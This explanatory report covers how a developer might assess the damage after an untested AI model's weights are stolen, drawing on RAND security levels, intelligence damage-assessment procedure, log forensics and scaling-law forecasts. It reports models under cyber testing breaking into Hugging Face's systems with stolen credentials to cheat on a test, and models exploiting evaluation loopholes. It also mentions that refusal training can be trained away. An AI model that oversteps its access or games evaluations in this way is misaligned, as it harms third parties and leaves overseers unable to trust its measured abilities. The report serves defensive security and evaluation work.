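# Assessing the damage when an AI model is stolen before its capabilities have been tested

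## What is unknown when an untested model is stolen

A damage assessment is the formal inquiry that follows the compromise of a secret. It establishes what the owner has lost, what the other side can do with it, and what the owner should do next. The owner usually knows what the secret contained, but the developer of a stolen AI model may not know what the model can do. Suppose an intruder copies a model from a company that has finished training it but is still testing whether it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Managers want to know how bad the loss is, and so does the government, to which the company may owe a report within days. Nobody can tell them yet, because the tests are unfinished.

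The intruder takes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, chose to study weights because they result from almost everything expensive in developing a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) for the models of the time. The thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement of the network that the numbers fit into. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from the weights' structure.

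A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or can act autonomously in dangerous ways. For example, testers might ask the model to find and exploit a software flaw, and score how far it gets. An unevaluated model has had none of this testing, or only part of it. Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and controlling who has an account.

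Developers link tests to safeguards through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their safety frameworks require stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two such levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. Until the tests are done, the developer of a stolen model cannot be sure whether the thief has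 a model below High, which leaves the existing bottlenecks in place, or a Critical one, which may be able to break into systems through flaws that defenders have no patch for.

If a developer bases its protection of a model's weights on the model's measured danger, it has no measurement to use until the model is evaluated. As a remedy, RAND mentions applying strong protection by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. Otherwise, a developer may give its most capable model only ordinary protection.

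### From training to release

The stages of development overlap and vary between companies, but they usually follow the same broad order, starting with initial training. During this stage, the developer knows how much computing power and data it has used and can watch the model's prediction error fall. These figures indicate general ability fairly well but are a poor guide to any particular dangerous skill.

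The developer next post-trains the model, teaching it to follow instructions, use tools, reason at length and refuse some requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. An estimate made when initial training ends can therefore be out of date a few weeks later.

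The developer then usually runs standard benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, which quickly show roughly how the model compares with its predecessors. Dangerous-capability evaluations take longer because they may need specialist testers, purpose-built environments and repeated attempts. Testers also try to break the model's safeguards, either during these evaluations or afterwards. The developer decides whether to release the model, and with what restrictions, only after all this testing.

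A model's weights are exposed to theft throughout the period before testing is complete. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection, and three of them can come before any release: training, research on the trained model, and use by the developer's own staff. A company that uses a model internally while evaluators are still testing it widens access to the model before learning what it can do.

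Finishing the tests would not have settled every question about what the stolen model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Evaluations fairly often end with this kind of uncertainty. The developer of an untested model faces more of it.

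### Four separate unknowns

The danger from a stolen model depends on four things, each of which requires different evidence: the model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards, whether it behaves as intended, and what the thief can do with it.

**Abilities.** Good benchmark scores do not show a model's abilities in enough detail. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as "jagged" because the same systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science can fail to count the objects in a picture. A developer that knows its new model writes excellent code has reason to suspect that the model is also good at breaking into computers, but would still have to check. The developer can continue the interrupted tests after the theft because it still has an identical version of the model, the retained copy.

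Safeguards matter much less for a stolen model than for a released one. Filters, monitoring and account controls run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a competent thief can train it away. RAND concluded that anyone who has the weights can feasibly abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. If the safeguards were never tested, that gap in the developer's knowledge is therefore partly irrelevant after a theft. Even if the developer had found the model safe to release with safeguards, that finding would not show that a stolen copy is safe without them.

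**Behaviour.** A model that can do a task may do it in ways its developer never wanted. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for their skill at exploiting software flaws gained access to the internet. By OpenAI's account, they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might have solutions to the test, and they found ways into its systems to cheat. In one instance, a model combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore learned something about the models' conduct from a test meant to measure skill. A stolen model that behaved this way could harm third parties the thief had no plan to attack, and it could also be an unreliable tool for the thief.

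A model's behaviour also affects measurements of its ability. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A low score is less reliable if the model's behaviour is untested than if it is well understood.

Studying the developer's retained copy cannot fully show how much harm the theft could cause, because much of that depends on the thief. An intelligence service with its own data centres and engineers can run a large model around the clock, give it tools and train it further. A disgruntled employee may have none of these resources, but can post the files online for people who do. The harm also depends on what the thief could already do. Many capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download them, so the relevant harm is what the stolen model makes possible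 beyond those. Estimating this added harm requires intelligence about the thief and up-to-date knowledge of rival models, and the developer's evaluation team may have little of either.

### How likely such a theft is

Public evidence is mostly about who could steal a leading developer's weights, and much less about how often anyone tries. The usual way to assess who could steal them comes from the RAND study, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. They catalogued 38 ways of attacking a developer, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They then defined five security levels, each named for the class of attacker it should stop.

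| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
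| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, on the few targets they value most |

The higher security levels cost much more. RAND's benchmarks have two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

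When RAND (2024) announced the study, it gave the example that an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, compared with more than 80 per cent for the best-resourced states. These figures are rough expert judgements about a single attempt, using one method of attack, on an average technology company with only basic security. They are not the odds of theft, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The chance of a complete theft from a better-defended developer could be much lower for any single attempt, though the overall chance rises with each further attempt.

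On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on this scale. According to Daily Sabah's account of the story, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify it.

Two unnamed sources would be thin support on their own, but a named expert and Anthropic itself have also described weaknesses. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council staffer who has examined both companies' protections. She told the Financial Times that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added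 that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI replied that it treats the security of its models as a priority, has many layers of protection and uses AI in them.

If the rating is right, a capable state that made the theft a priority would have a good chance of succeeding. A company just below level 3 cannot count on stopping insiders or organised criminals either, because protection against them begins at that level. The rating doesn't give a yearly probability of theft, which would also depend on how many attackers try and how hard. But it does suggest that an assessment should start with a well-resourced state among the suspects.

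### The record so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of an unreleased model from a leading developer. The findings in the Financial Times story concern how well the companies could resist an attack and do not establish that one has succeeded, according to newmoney's Greek summary, *Financial Times*. Any account of how to assess such a theft therefore has to draw on related cases, evaluation results and counter-espionage practice.

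Earlier leaks of leading models are only loosely comparable, because the developers already had some knowledge of what their models could do. RAND counts at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two", citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had already given its model to outside researchers and published test results for it, and Mistral had given its model to early customers.

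A case from the autumn of 2026 is closer in one respect, because it was a break-in. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, was breached twice in October. According to Инк, a Russian business magazine, the company's statement of 9 November lists model weights among the compromised data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, refers more loosely to "datasets and other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* relays a Bloomberg report that attackers reached "partially created" models. None of these accounts identifies the models or indicates what they could do. Fireworks is not a leading developer, so the statement about leading developers still holds, but it would now be hard to defend the broader claim that no theft of weights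 has ever come to light.

The Fireworks case also shows that a victim's first account can change within days. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) describes how events unfolded for one customer, the software company Notion. On 2 November, Fireworks believed that the intruders had reached only synthetic test data. On 6 November, it warned that they might have real customer records, and it confirmed the list on 8 November.

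The absence of a confirmed theft is decent evidence that nobody has stolen an unreleased model from a leading developer and posted it online or tried to sell it, since doing so would probably reveal the theft. It is much weaker evidence that spies haven't stolen one, because they gain by keeping the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Companies can also keep breaches from the public. *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*, from GZERO Media, recounts that after a hacker got into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023, the company told its employees but not the public, who learned of it later from the New York Times.

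## How damage assessments work, and how investigators establish what was taken

A company that suspects a theft of this kind needs a procedure for assessing the damage, and American intelligence agencies have a written one. It is set out in *Damage Assessments*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments* identifies it as Intelligence Community Directive 732 of 27 June 2014. In April 2026 it was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. The directive covers classified intelligence, which would not normally include a private developer's weights, so a developer can use the method but has no duty to follow it.

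Agencies must carry out a damage assessment when they know or suspect that someone has compromised classified intelligence, if the compromise may damage national security. A US statute adds deadlines for significant cases. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Notice and Damage Assessment with Respect to Significant Unauthorized Disclosure or Compromise*, the Director must tell Congress's intelligence committees within seven days of learning of a real or possible compromise. If the disclosure did happen, an assessment must also begin within seven days.

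### The steps of an espionage assessment

Suppose an agency loses a file describing how it intercepts a foreign ministry's messages. The agency may begin with what the directive calls an equity review, a quick inventory of what may be missing, who produced it, which departments have a stake in it and which operations it could affect. The review contains no analysis or recommendations. It might show that one agency wrote the file, a second relies on the intercepts, and two current operations depend on them. The damage assessment that follows also covers how the loss happened, how much material it involved and how long it went on.

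Assessors next work out what the file reveals by reading it as the ministry would. It gives away the tapped line and the method of tapping it. It may also contain a detail that only someone inside the ministry could have supplied, which would put that person in danger. ODNI also tells assessors to consider the remaining life of the systems involved. The loss is smaller if the agency planned to retire its equipment next month than if it had just installed it.

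The assessors can then estimate what the other side can do. The ministry could replace its equipment, send false messages down the tapped line, or hunt for the informant. Under the directive, assessors also consider whether a foreign intelligence service was involved, how likely the holder is to pass the material on, and what would happen if it did. The answers depend on who has the file, so they often remain rough long after the agency knows exactly what it lost.

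Some of those affected need a warning before the estimate is finished. The agency must inform any other agency whose information or interests the loss affects. It must consult the Director's office before telling a foreign government. It normally withholds details of the security weaknesses that allowed the compromise, presumably because some have not been fixed. The affected parties also check the draft assessment for factual errors.

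Finally, the assessment must identify the weaknesses in security, staffing or organisation that contributed to the loss, point out where more damage will occur if nobody acts, and recommend changes. The head of the agency must carry out these changes and report when they are done. These steps must not unduly interfere with criminal investigations. This can be hard to avoid because closing an intruder's account, for example, stops the loss but also alerts a suspect whom the police may be watching.

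### Files opened and files taken

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, copied classified documents and gave many of them to journalists. American officials publicly estimated that he took as many as 1.7 million documents, far more than newspapers published. The agency's records showed what he had looked at more reliably than what he had taken. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in 2014 that assessors assumed Snowden had taken everything he touched. Later that year James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told the *Washington Post* that Snowden seemed to have taken less than officials first feared, because he had been unable to download much of what he had viewed. A 2016 review by the House intelligence committee still put the number taken at 1.5 million. Snowden disputed the official figures.

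Flynn's assumption was a reasonable way to protect people. An agency that wrongly treats a file as safe may leave an informant in place to be arrested. That is usually more serious than the expense of replacing equipment or abandoning an operation because the agency wrongly treated a file as lost. The precaution becomes misleading when others quote it as a finding and report the number of files someone could have taken as the number he took. Assessors can avoid this by keeping one list of what they can show was taken, which they use to state facts, and a longer list of what the intruder could have reached, which they use to plan protective measures.

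The US Department of Defense includes a similar caution in a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), which applies to companies that hold certain sensitive but unclassified defence information. The clause's definition of "compromise" includes cases in which unauthorised copying "may have occurred". A contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and few contractors will know by then what was taken. The contractor must also look for the computers, servers, data and accounts involved, and check other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached.

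The same clause requires the contractor to preserve images of the affected systems (complete copies of their contents) and relevant records of network traffic for at least 90 days after submitting its report, so that the department can request them. If the department decides to run its own damage assessment, it works from this material.

The clause applies to a developer only for systems that handle the defence information it covers, and an unreleased model may well be on other systems. Preserving the evidence is still sensible, because wiping and rebuilding a breached server destroys the best record of what the intruder did on it. But a developer can only preserve records that still exist when it discovers the breach. If it deletes its traffic logs every 30 days and the intruder broke in two months ago, the relevant logs are already gone.

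### What changes when the secret is a model

An agency that knows which file it lost can read its own copy and may have a fair idea the same day of what the other side has learned. A developer can't do this with its model's weights, because they are billions of numbers and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the model can find flaws in a bank's software. The developer has to run the model on suitable tasks and measure how it does, which may take weeks, so the espionage procedure is held up at its second step.

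The developer can still test its own copy of the model repeatedly, in private, and without finding the thief. An army that loses its newest missile is worse off if it has no second one to take apart. But the developer must have kept the same version that was stolen, which is not guaranteed.

Another difference is that an agency can remove much of the value of stolen information by changing a code or withdrawing an exposed informant, whereas a developer cannot alter a thief's copy of a model. That copy loses value only as other models catch up with it. To answer the directive's question about the remaining life of a system, assessors therefore have to estimate how soon comparable models will be freely available.

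These differences make it easier to assume the worst at the start. In the Snowden case, treating everything as lost meant reviewing an enormous number of documents across many programmes. With a model, the developer would start by testing its retained copy, which it intended to do anyway. If the intruder turns out not to have copied the weights, the developer has lost little by testing early. Other responses, such as warning governments or shutting down internal use of the model, do more harm when the assumption is wrong, so the developer needs better evidence of what was taken before choosing them.

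### Which version left, and what went with it

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. By the time testing starts, a company's storage may contain the raw model from the end of initial training, several post-trained versions, a research version without refusal training, and a compressed version that is cheaper to run. A thief may be able to do much more with some of these than with others. The raw model needs further work before it follows instructions reliably, whereas a version without refusal training may comply with dangerous requests straight away.

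Investigators can match the file the intruder reached to a saved version of the model, or checkpoint, by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if even one number in the file does, so two files with the same hash are for practical purposes certain to be identical. But a company may automatically delete old checkpoints because they take up a lot of space. Stopping these deletions should be one of the first things it does after discovering a breach. Otherwise, it could end up testing a similar version and treating the results as if they came from the stolen one.

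Investigators also need to establish whether the copy is complete. Companies usually split a large model's weights across many files, and a thief with half of them cannot simply run half the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can compress weights heavily before sending them out, so investigators cannot tell from the volume of outgoing traffic alone how much of the model was taken. The thief may also have files that the records don't show being taken. The same weights may be in central storage, on the servers that run the model and in a backup, so an intruder who failed to get a file in one place may have found it in another. A skilled thief may also be able to run the model without its architecture file. A developer should call a copy incomplete only if it can show that the intruder had no route to the missing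 parts.

The date of the theft helps narrow down which version was taken, because the thief could only have copied checkpoints that already existed. It also determines how long the thief has had to get the model running, adapt it and use it. Investigators should give a range of dates, because the first suspicious log entry shows only that the intruder was inside by then. If the range covers two weeks when the developer saved three checkpoints, all three remain candidates until other evidence rules some out. The developer can reasonably start by testing the most capable of them.

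A developer's network usually holds other valuable things besides the model's weights. The code that runs the model saves a thief time, and so does a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Training code and data would help the thief develop the model further. Even unfinished test results could be useful, because they indicate which dangerous tasks the model is already good at. An investigator who finds that a thief took the weights should therefore check what else the thief could have opened with the same account.

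Some of this material may be outside the company, where an inventory limited to the developer's own servers would miss it. Developers give outside testers access to unreleased models, and the testers then hold sensitive material too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts what it holds into four classes of sensitivity. The second-highest includes test results and outputs from private models, and the keys that give access to models without their production safeguards. The highest covers information such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

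People can also take know-how without copying a file. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. US prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The article also reports, citing people familiar with the company's practices, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The charge concerns eavesdropping, not stolen weights, but the case shows how much an inventory of copied files could leave out. If an insider is the suspect, investigators also need to know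 which meetings the person attended and what they looked up.

### What logs can and cannot prove

Most of the evidence on these points comes from logs, the records that computers automatically keep of how people and programs use them. Investigators can use each kind of log to answer only a fairly narrow question.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in log | An account signed in at a certain time, from a certain address | Who was using the account |
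| File-access log | The account read a particular file | Whether the contents left the company |
| Network record | A machine sent a certain amount of data to an outside address | What the data contained, if the sender encrypted it |
| Image of a breached machine | Programs, files and traces still on the machine | What the intruder erased beforehand |
| Query log of a hosted model | What users asked and what the model answered | What they did with the answers |

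Investigators build a case by combining these records. In a hypothetical case, an engineer's account signs in from an unfamiliar country at night and reads every file of one checkpoint. Over the next three days, the machine it used sends encrypted data to a rented server abroad. An image of that machine shows that someone packed the weights into an archive just before the transfers began. No single fact proves the theft, but together they make other explanations unlikely. Because the data was encrypted, investigators still can't confirm that the archive was what was sent, or that it arrived intact.

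Finding no evidence of copying is much harder to interpret. It is reassuring if the company records every read of its weights, stores those records where an intruder cannot alter them, and has kept them for the whole period. Many companies could not meet all three conditions. Some cloud storage services record reads of individual files only if the customer turns the feature on, and an intruder with administrator access may be able to turn it off. Servers also load the weights many times in normal operation, so one more read may not stand out. An insider who copies files to a portable disk leaves no trace in the network records.

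Investigators should report what they checked along with what they found. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after intruders entered the company's systems in July 2026, separated the internal datasets and credentials that the company knew they had accessed from the customer and partner data that it was still checking. A developer could report on its model weights in the same way. It could state, for example, that an intruder had access to the storage for nine days, and that file-access logs show no reads of the weights but cover only the last four days, leaving the first five unchecked.

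The best evidence sometimes comes from outside the developer, as when a copy appears online or a criminal offers a sample for sale. The developer can then compare it with its own checkpoints. Brown and colleagues also tested forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help an owner recognise a stolen copy, and found them cheap and reasonably robust. A developer that marked each internal copy differently might learn which one the thief took. But it must add the marks before the theft, and it needs the stolen copy to read them. It can't get that copy if a spy service keeps the model on its own machines.

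### Access without the weights: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, some people gained access to an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, though no one has reported that they obtained its weights. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 large technology firms because it worried that hackers could use the model to find software flaws. The company confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg, which broke the story, reported that the users belonged to a small private online forum and got in by several means, including access that one of them had as a worker at an Anthropic contractor.

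People who use a model in this way send it requests and receive its answers, while the weights normally stay on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Investigators should still confirm that the vendor's environment had no route to the weights. If it had none, their main task is to find out who used the model, for how long and what they obtained. A complete query log would show most of this, and the developer can end the access by closing the accounts. With stolen weights, the developer can neither log the queries nor end the access.

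If the users had asked the model to find flaws in a widely used program, they could exploit those flaws even after their accounts were closed, until somebody fixed them. There is no public indication that this happened, but the possibility is why an assessment of unauthorised access should cover the model's answers as well as the list of users. Unlike the developer of an unevaluated model, Anthropic had already formed a view of its model's hacking ability, so it knew roughly what the intruders could do with it. Daily Sabah notes, however, that critics had accused the company of exaggerating the model's powers.

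### An inventory that kept growing: Fireworks AI

The two breaches at Fireworks AI came closer to a theft of weights. In the first, an intruder used internal company credentials to get into a limited number of customer accounts. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the company's notices. Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models, datasets or training data. At that point, it knew only that the intruder had reached stored secrets, such as passwords and keys that customers' evaluation jobs used. It later reported access to billing information as well and, for a limited set of accounts, to "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models".

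The first notice may have been accurate when Fireworks wrote it. It described what investigators had found by then, and they were still looking. But a customer would have been wrong to read it as confirmation that its models were safe. A customer who did might have put off checking which versions it had on the service, and lost time or records as a result.

The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran unauthorised programs on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the activity within about a day. The intruder could reach tens of thousands of files, according to UNN, citing Bloomberg. Despite the quick detection, the company had many files to sort through and was still revising its account to customers in November. The November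 statement listing model weights, which Инк reported, does not specify which of the affected files the intruder copied.

How serious that item is depends on what the models were, which probably only their owners know. Fireworks mainly helps businesses use open-weight models, so some of the incomplete models may have been open ones that customers were adapting. In that case, a thief would gain only the customer's adaptations, since anyone can download the originals. But a business might equally have been training a new model. Each customer has to identify its own affected files, work out how far training had got and check that it still has a matching copy. The hosting company can supply the logs, but it may not know what the model was for.

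In *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*, Gil reports that Fireworks believes the culprits were a criminal group engaged in "LLMjacking", which means stealing credentials to use AI models at someone else's expense or to sell the access. The security firm Palo Alto Networks was helping with the forensic work. If Fireworks is right, the group wanted computing time more than models, and may not have used any weights it reached. This makes a sophisticated follow-up less likely but doesn't rule it out, because criminals can sell files they have no use for themselves.

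The stolen credentials also caused damage. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a shared storage area. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) describes how an attacker used that key to copy records of coding sessions, some of which contained further credentials. The attacker used those to get into other Cursor systems, and on 29 October planted a tampered extension in Cursor's online marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. As many as 5,000 users may have received it. An investigator who had listed the original key as a minor loss beside the datasets and models would have missed how the attacker did this. A developer that loses weights should, on the first day, cancel every credential the intruder could reach, including those it has issued to testers and suppliers, and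 then check what anyone did with them before they were cancelled.

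## Estimating the model's abilities from its training records

A developer has no time to run new tests on the day it discovers the theft, but it can read months of training records within hours. It can use them to roughly estimate the model's general ability, though they provide much less information about a specific skill such as breaking into a well-defended network.

### What is already on file

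The developer knows how much computation it used to train the model. Engineers measure this in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. They estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by about six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes roughly 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the developer's previous model took a third of that, the stolen model is a moderate step up in scale.

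The training logs also contain the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. Developers usually also measure loss on text held back from training, so that a model can't score well by memorising. Other logs list the tasks engineers trained the model on after its initial training. If they rewarded it for solving hacking puzzles, for example, it is probably better at hacking than an assessor would predict from its general ability.

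The previous model's test results are a natural baseline. If that model could already complete most of a simulated attack, the new one probably can too, and the developer can say so on the first day. If it failed the whole test, the developer knows much less, because the new model may be slightly better or much better.

Tests on earlier checkpoints of the stolen model are better evidence than the predecessor's results, but they can also be out of date. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, received two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at different times. It tested them on simulated corporate networks with no active defences, starting with the attacker already inside. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the later version completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. No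 model, including the earlier version, had completed the second network before. A developer that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the later one.

A success by an earlier checkpoint is more informative about the finished model than a failure. If a checkpoint from three weeks ago wrote a working attack, the finished model very likely can write one too, unless later training damaged the skill. If the checkpoint failed, the finished model may still succeed. If the thief took the older checkpoint, that checkpoint's own results are the relevant ones.

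Staff who have used the model may know of abilities that no test has recorded. An engineer may have watched it find a serious flaw in the company's own software, or noticed that it could work unattended for a day. Investigators should ask for specific incidents and look up the saved conversations, because general impressions of a new model are unreliable and the people who built it may be too enthusiastic. They can also search the records of internal use for security or biology work. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the model can't do such work, since most staff have no reason to ask a model for help with a weapon.

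### Scaling laws

Developers know roughly how loss should change as they make models bigger. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022, and it usually goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because text is partly unpredictable. Many different words could follow "She opened the", for example. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to completed training runs. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If α is 0.3, making the model ten times larger cuts the second term by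 about half, so each further halving requires adding ten times as many parameters as the one before.

Developers use the formula mainly to decide how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. It is less dependable for forecasting the loss of a very large run from much smaller ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports experiments in which the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between the small and large runs widened.

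After a theft, the developer can read the model's final loss from the training logs and should compare it with the loss it predicted before the run. If the actual loss is clearly lower, some change in data or method worked better than expected, and an estimate of the model's skills based on computing power alone may be too low.

Skills are harder to predict than loss, partly because loss is an average over a huge amount of mostly ordinary text, which smooths out irregularities. Very little of that text is about exploiting operating system flaws, so a model could get much better at it with little effect on its loss.

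Many dangerous tasks also require a long series of correct steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and the model must get every one right, with the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 90 per cent, the model completes the attack about 12 per cent of the time. This rises to about 36 per cent if the chance is 95 per cent, and to 82 per cent if it is 99 per cent. So steady improvement at each step produces a steep rise in completed attacks. Real steps are not independent, and a model can often correct its mistakes, but this steepness still makes it hard to forecast a model's abilities from those of weaker models.

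### From loss to benchmark scores

Researchers disagree about how well loss predicts a model's abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the usual forecasts: that average loss contains all the information needed to predict performance on every task, and that each task's score follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for the first assumption. It reports on models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. Their results on standard tasks fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, whatever the size or method. But models of these sizes score close to chance on some tasks, including school mathematics and programming, so for those the paper measures how well a model predicts the correct answer when shown it, which is easier than producing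 the answer unaided.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, got a much less favourable result with a more varied group of models. They ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared this ranking with the models' results on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

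These findings are compatible, because Patel and colleagues' models differed in their training data, design and post-training. Two checkpoints from the same initial training run differ in few of these respects, so a developer can reasonably use loss to judge which is better. A stolen model and its predecessor may differ in all three, which would make their losses a poor basis for comparing them.

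Patel and colleagues also tried a more targeted measurement, giving each model an expert's written solution to a problem and recording how closely its predictions matched the text, token by token. Combining these measurements raised the correlation to 0.81. The method takes little compute because the model only has to read the solution, and it can detect partial progress in a model that still fails the task. A developer that had done this regularly during training would have a useful record if the model were stolen. However, the developer would need expert solutions to dangerous tasks, and none of the six benchmarks involved attacking computer systems.

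Another approach is to leave out loss and forecast scores directly from computing power. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted this formula to their scores on 12 benchmarks:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is the computing power used in training. A and α differ for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict the results of larger ones, which took up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

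Predictions this accurate would be very useful after a theft, but the conditions that made them possible may not hold for a dangerous skill. When fitting their curve, Krajewski and colleagues excluded any run that scored less than five points above chance, because scores that low varied too much. For a skill that has only just become possible, the developer may have only such scores. If every smaller model failed to build a working attack, the developer has no curve to extrapolate to the stolen model.

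Forecasts also get worse as the gap in computing power widens between the target model and the models used to predict its abilities. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts of how often models would solve a benchmark's problems were useful only when they drew on models within a factor of about 100 of the target's computing power. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI did better with GPT-4, predicting its average result on a programming test from models with a thousandth of its computing power. But results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew, which matters if the developer is worried about one particular kind of attack. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that only a minority of scaling laws for specific tasks extrapolate reliably.

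The formulas that start from loss or the computing power used in training also mostly describe models as they are after initial training. Bengio and colleagues identify post-training as a growing source of improvement. A developer that has post-trained its model heavily has to add an allowance for this improvement, and none of the formulas here provides one.

### A forecast on the Epoch Capabilities Index

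A developer can avoid some of these problems by forecasting from the results of finished models, which already include the effects of post-training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

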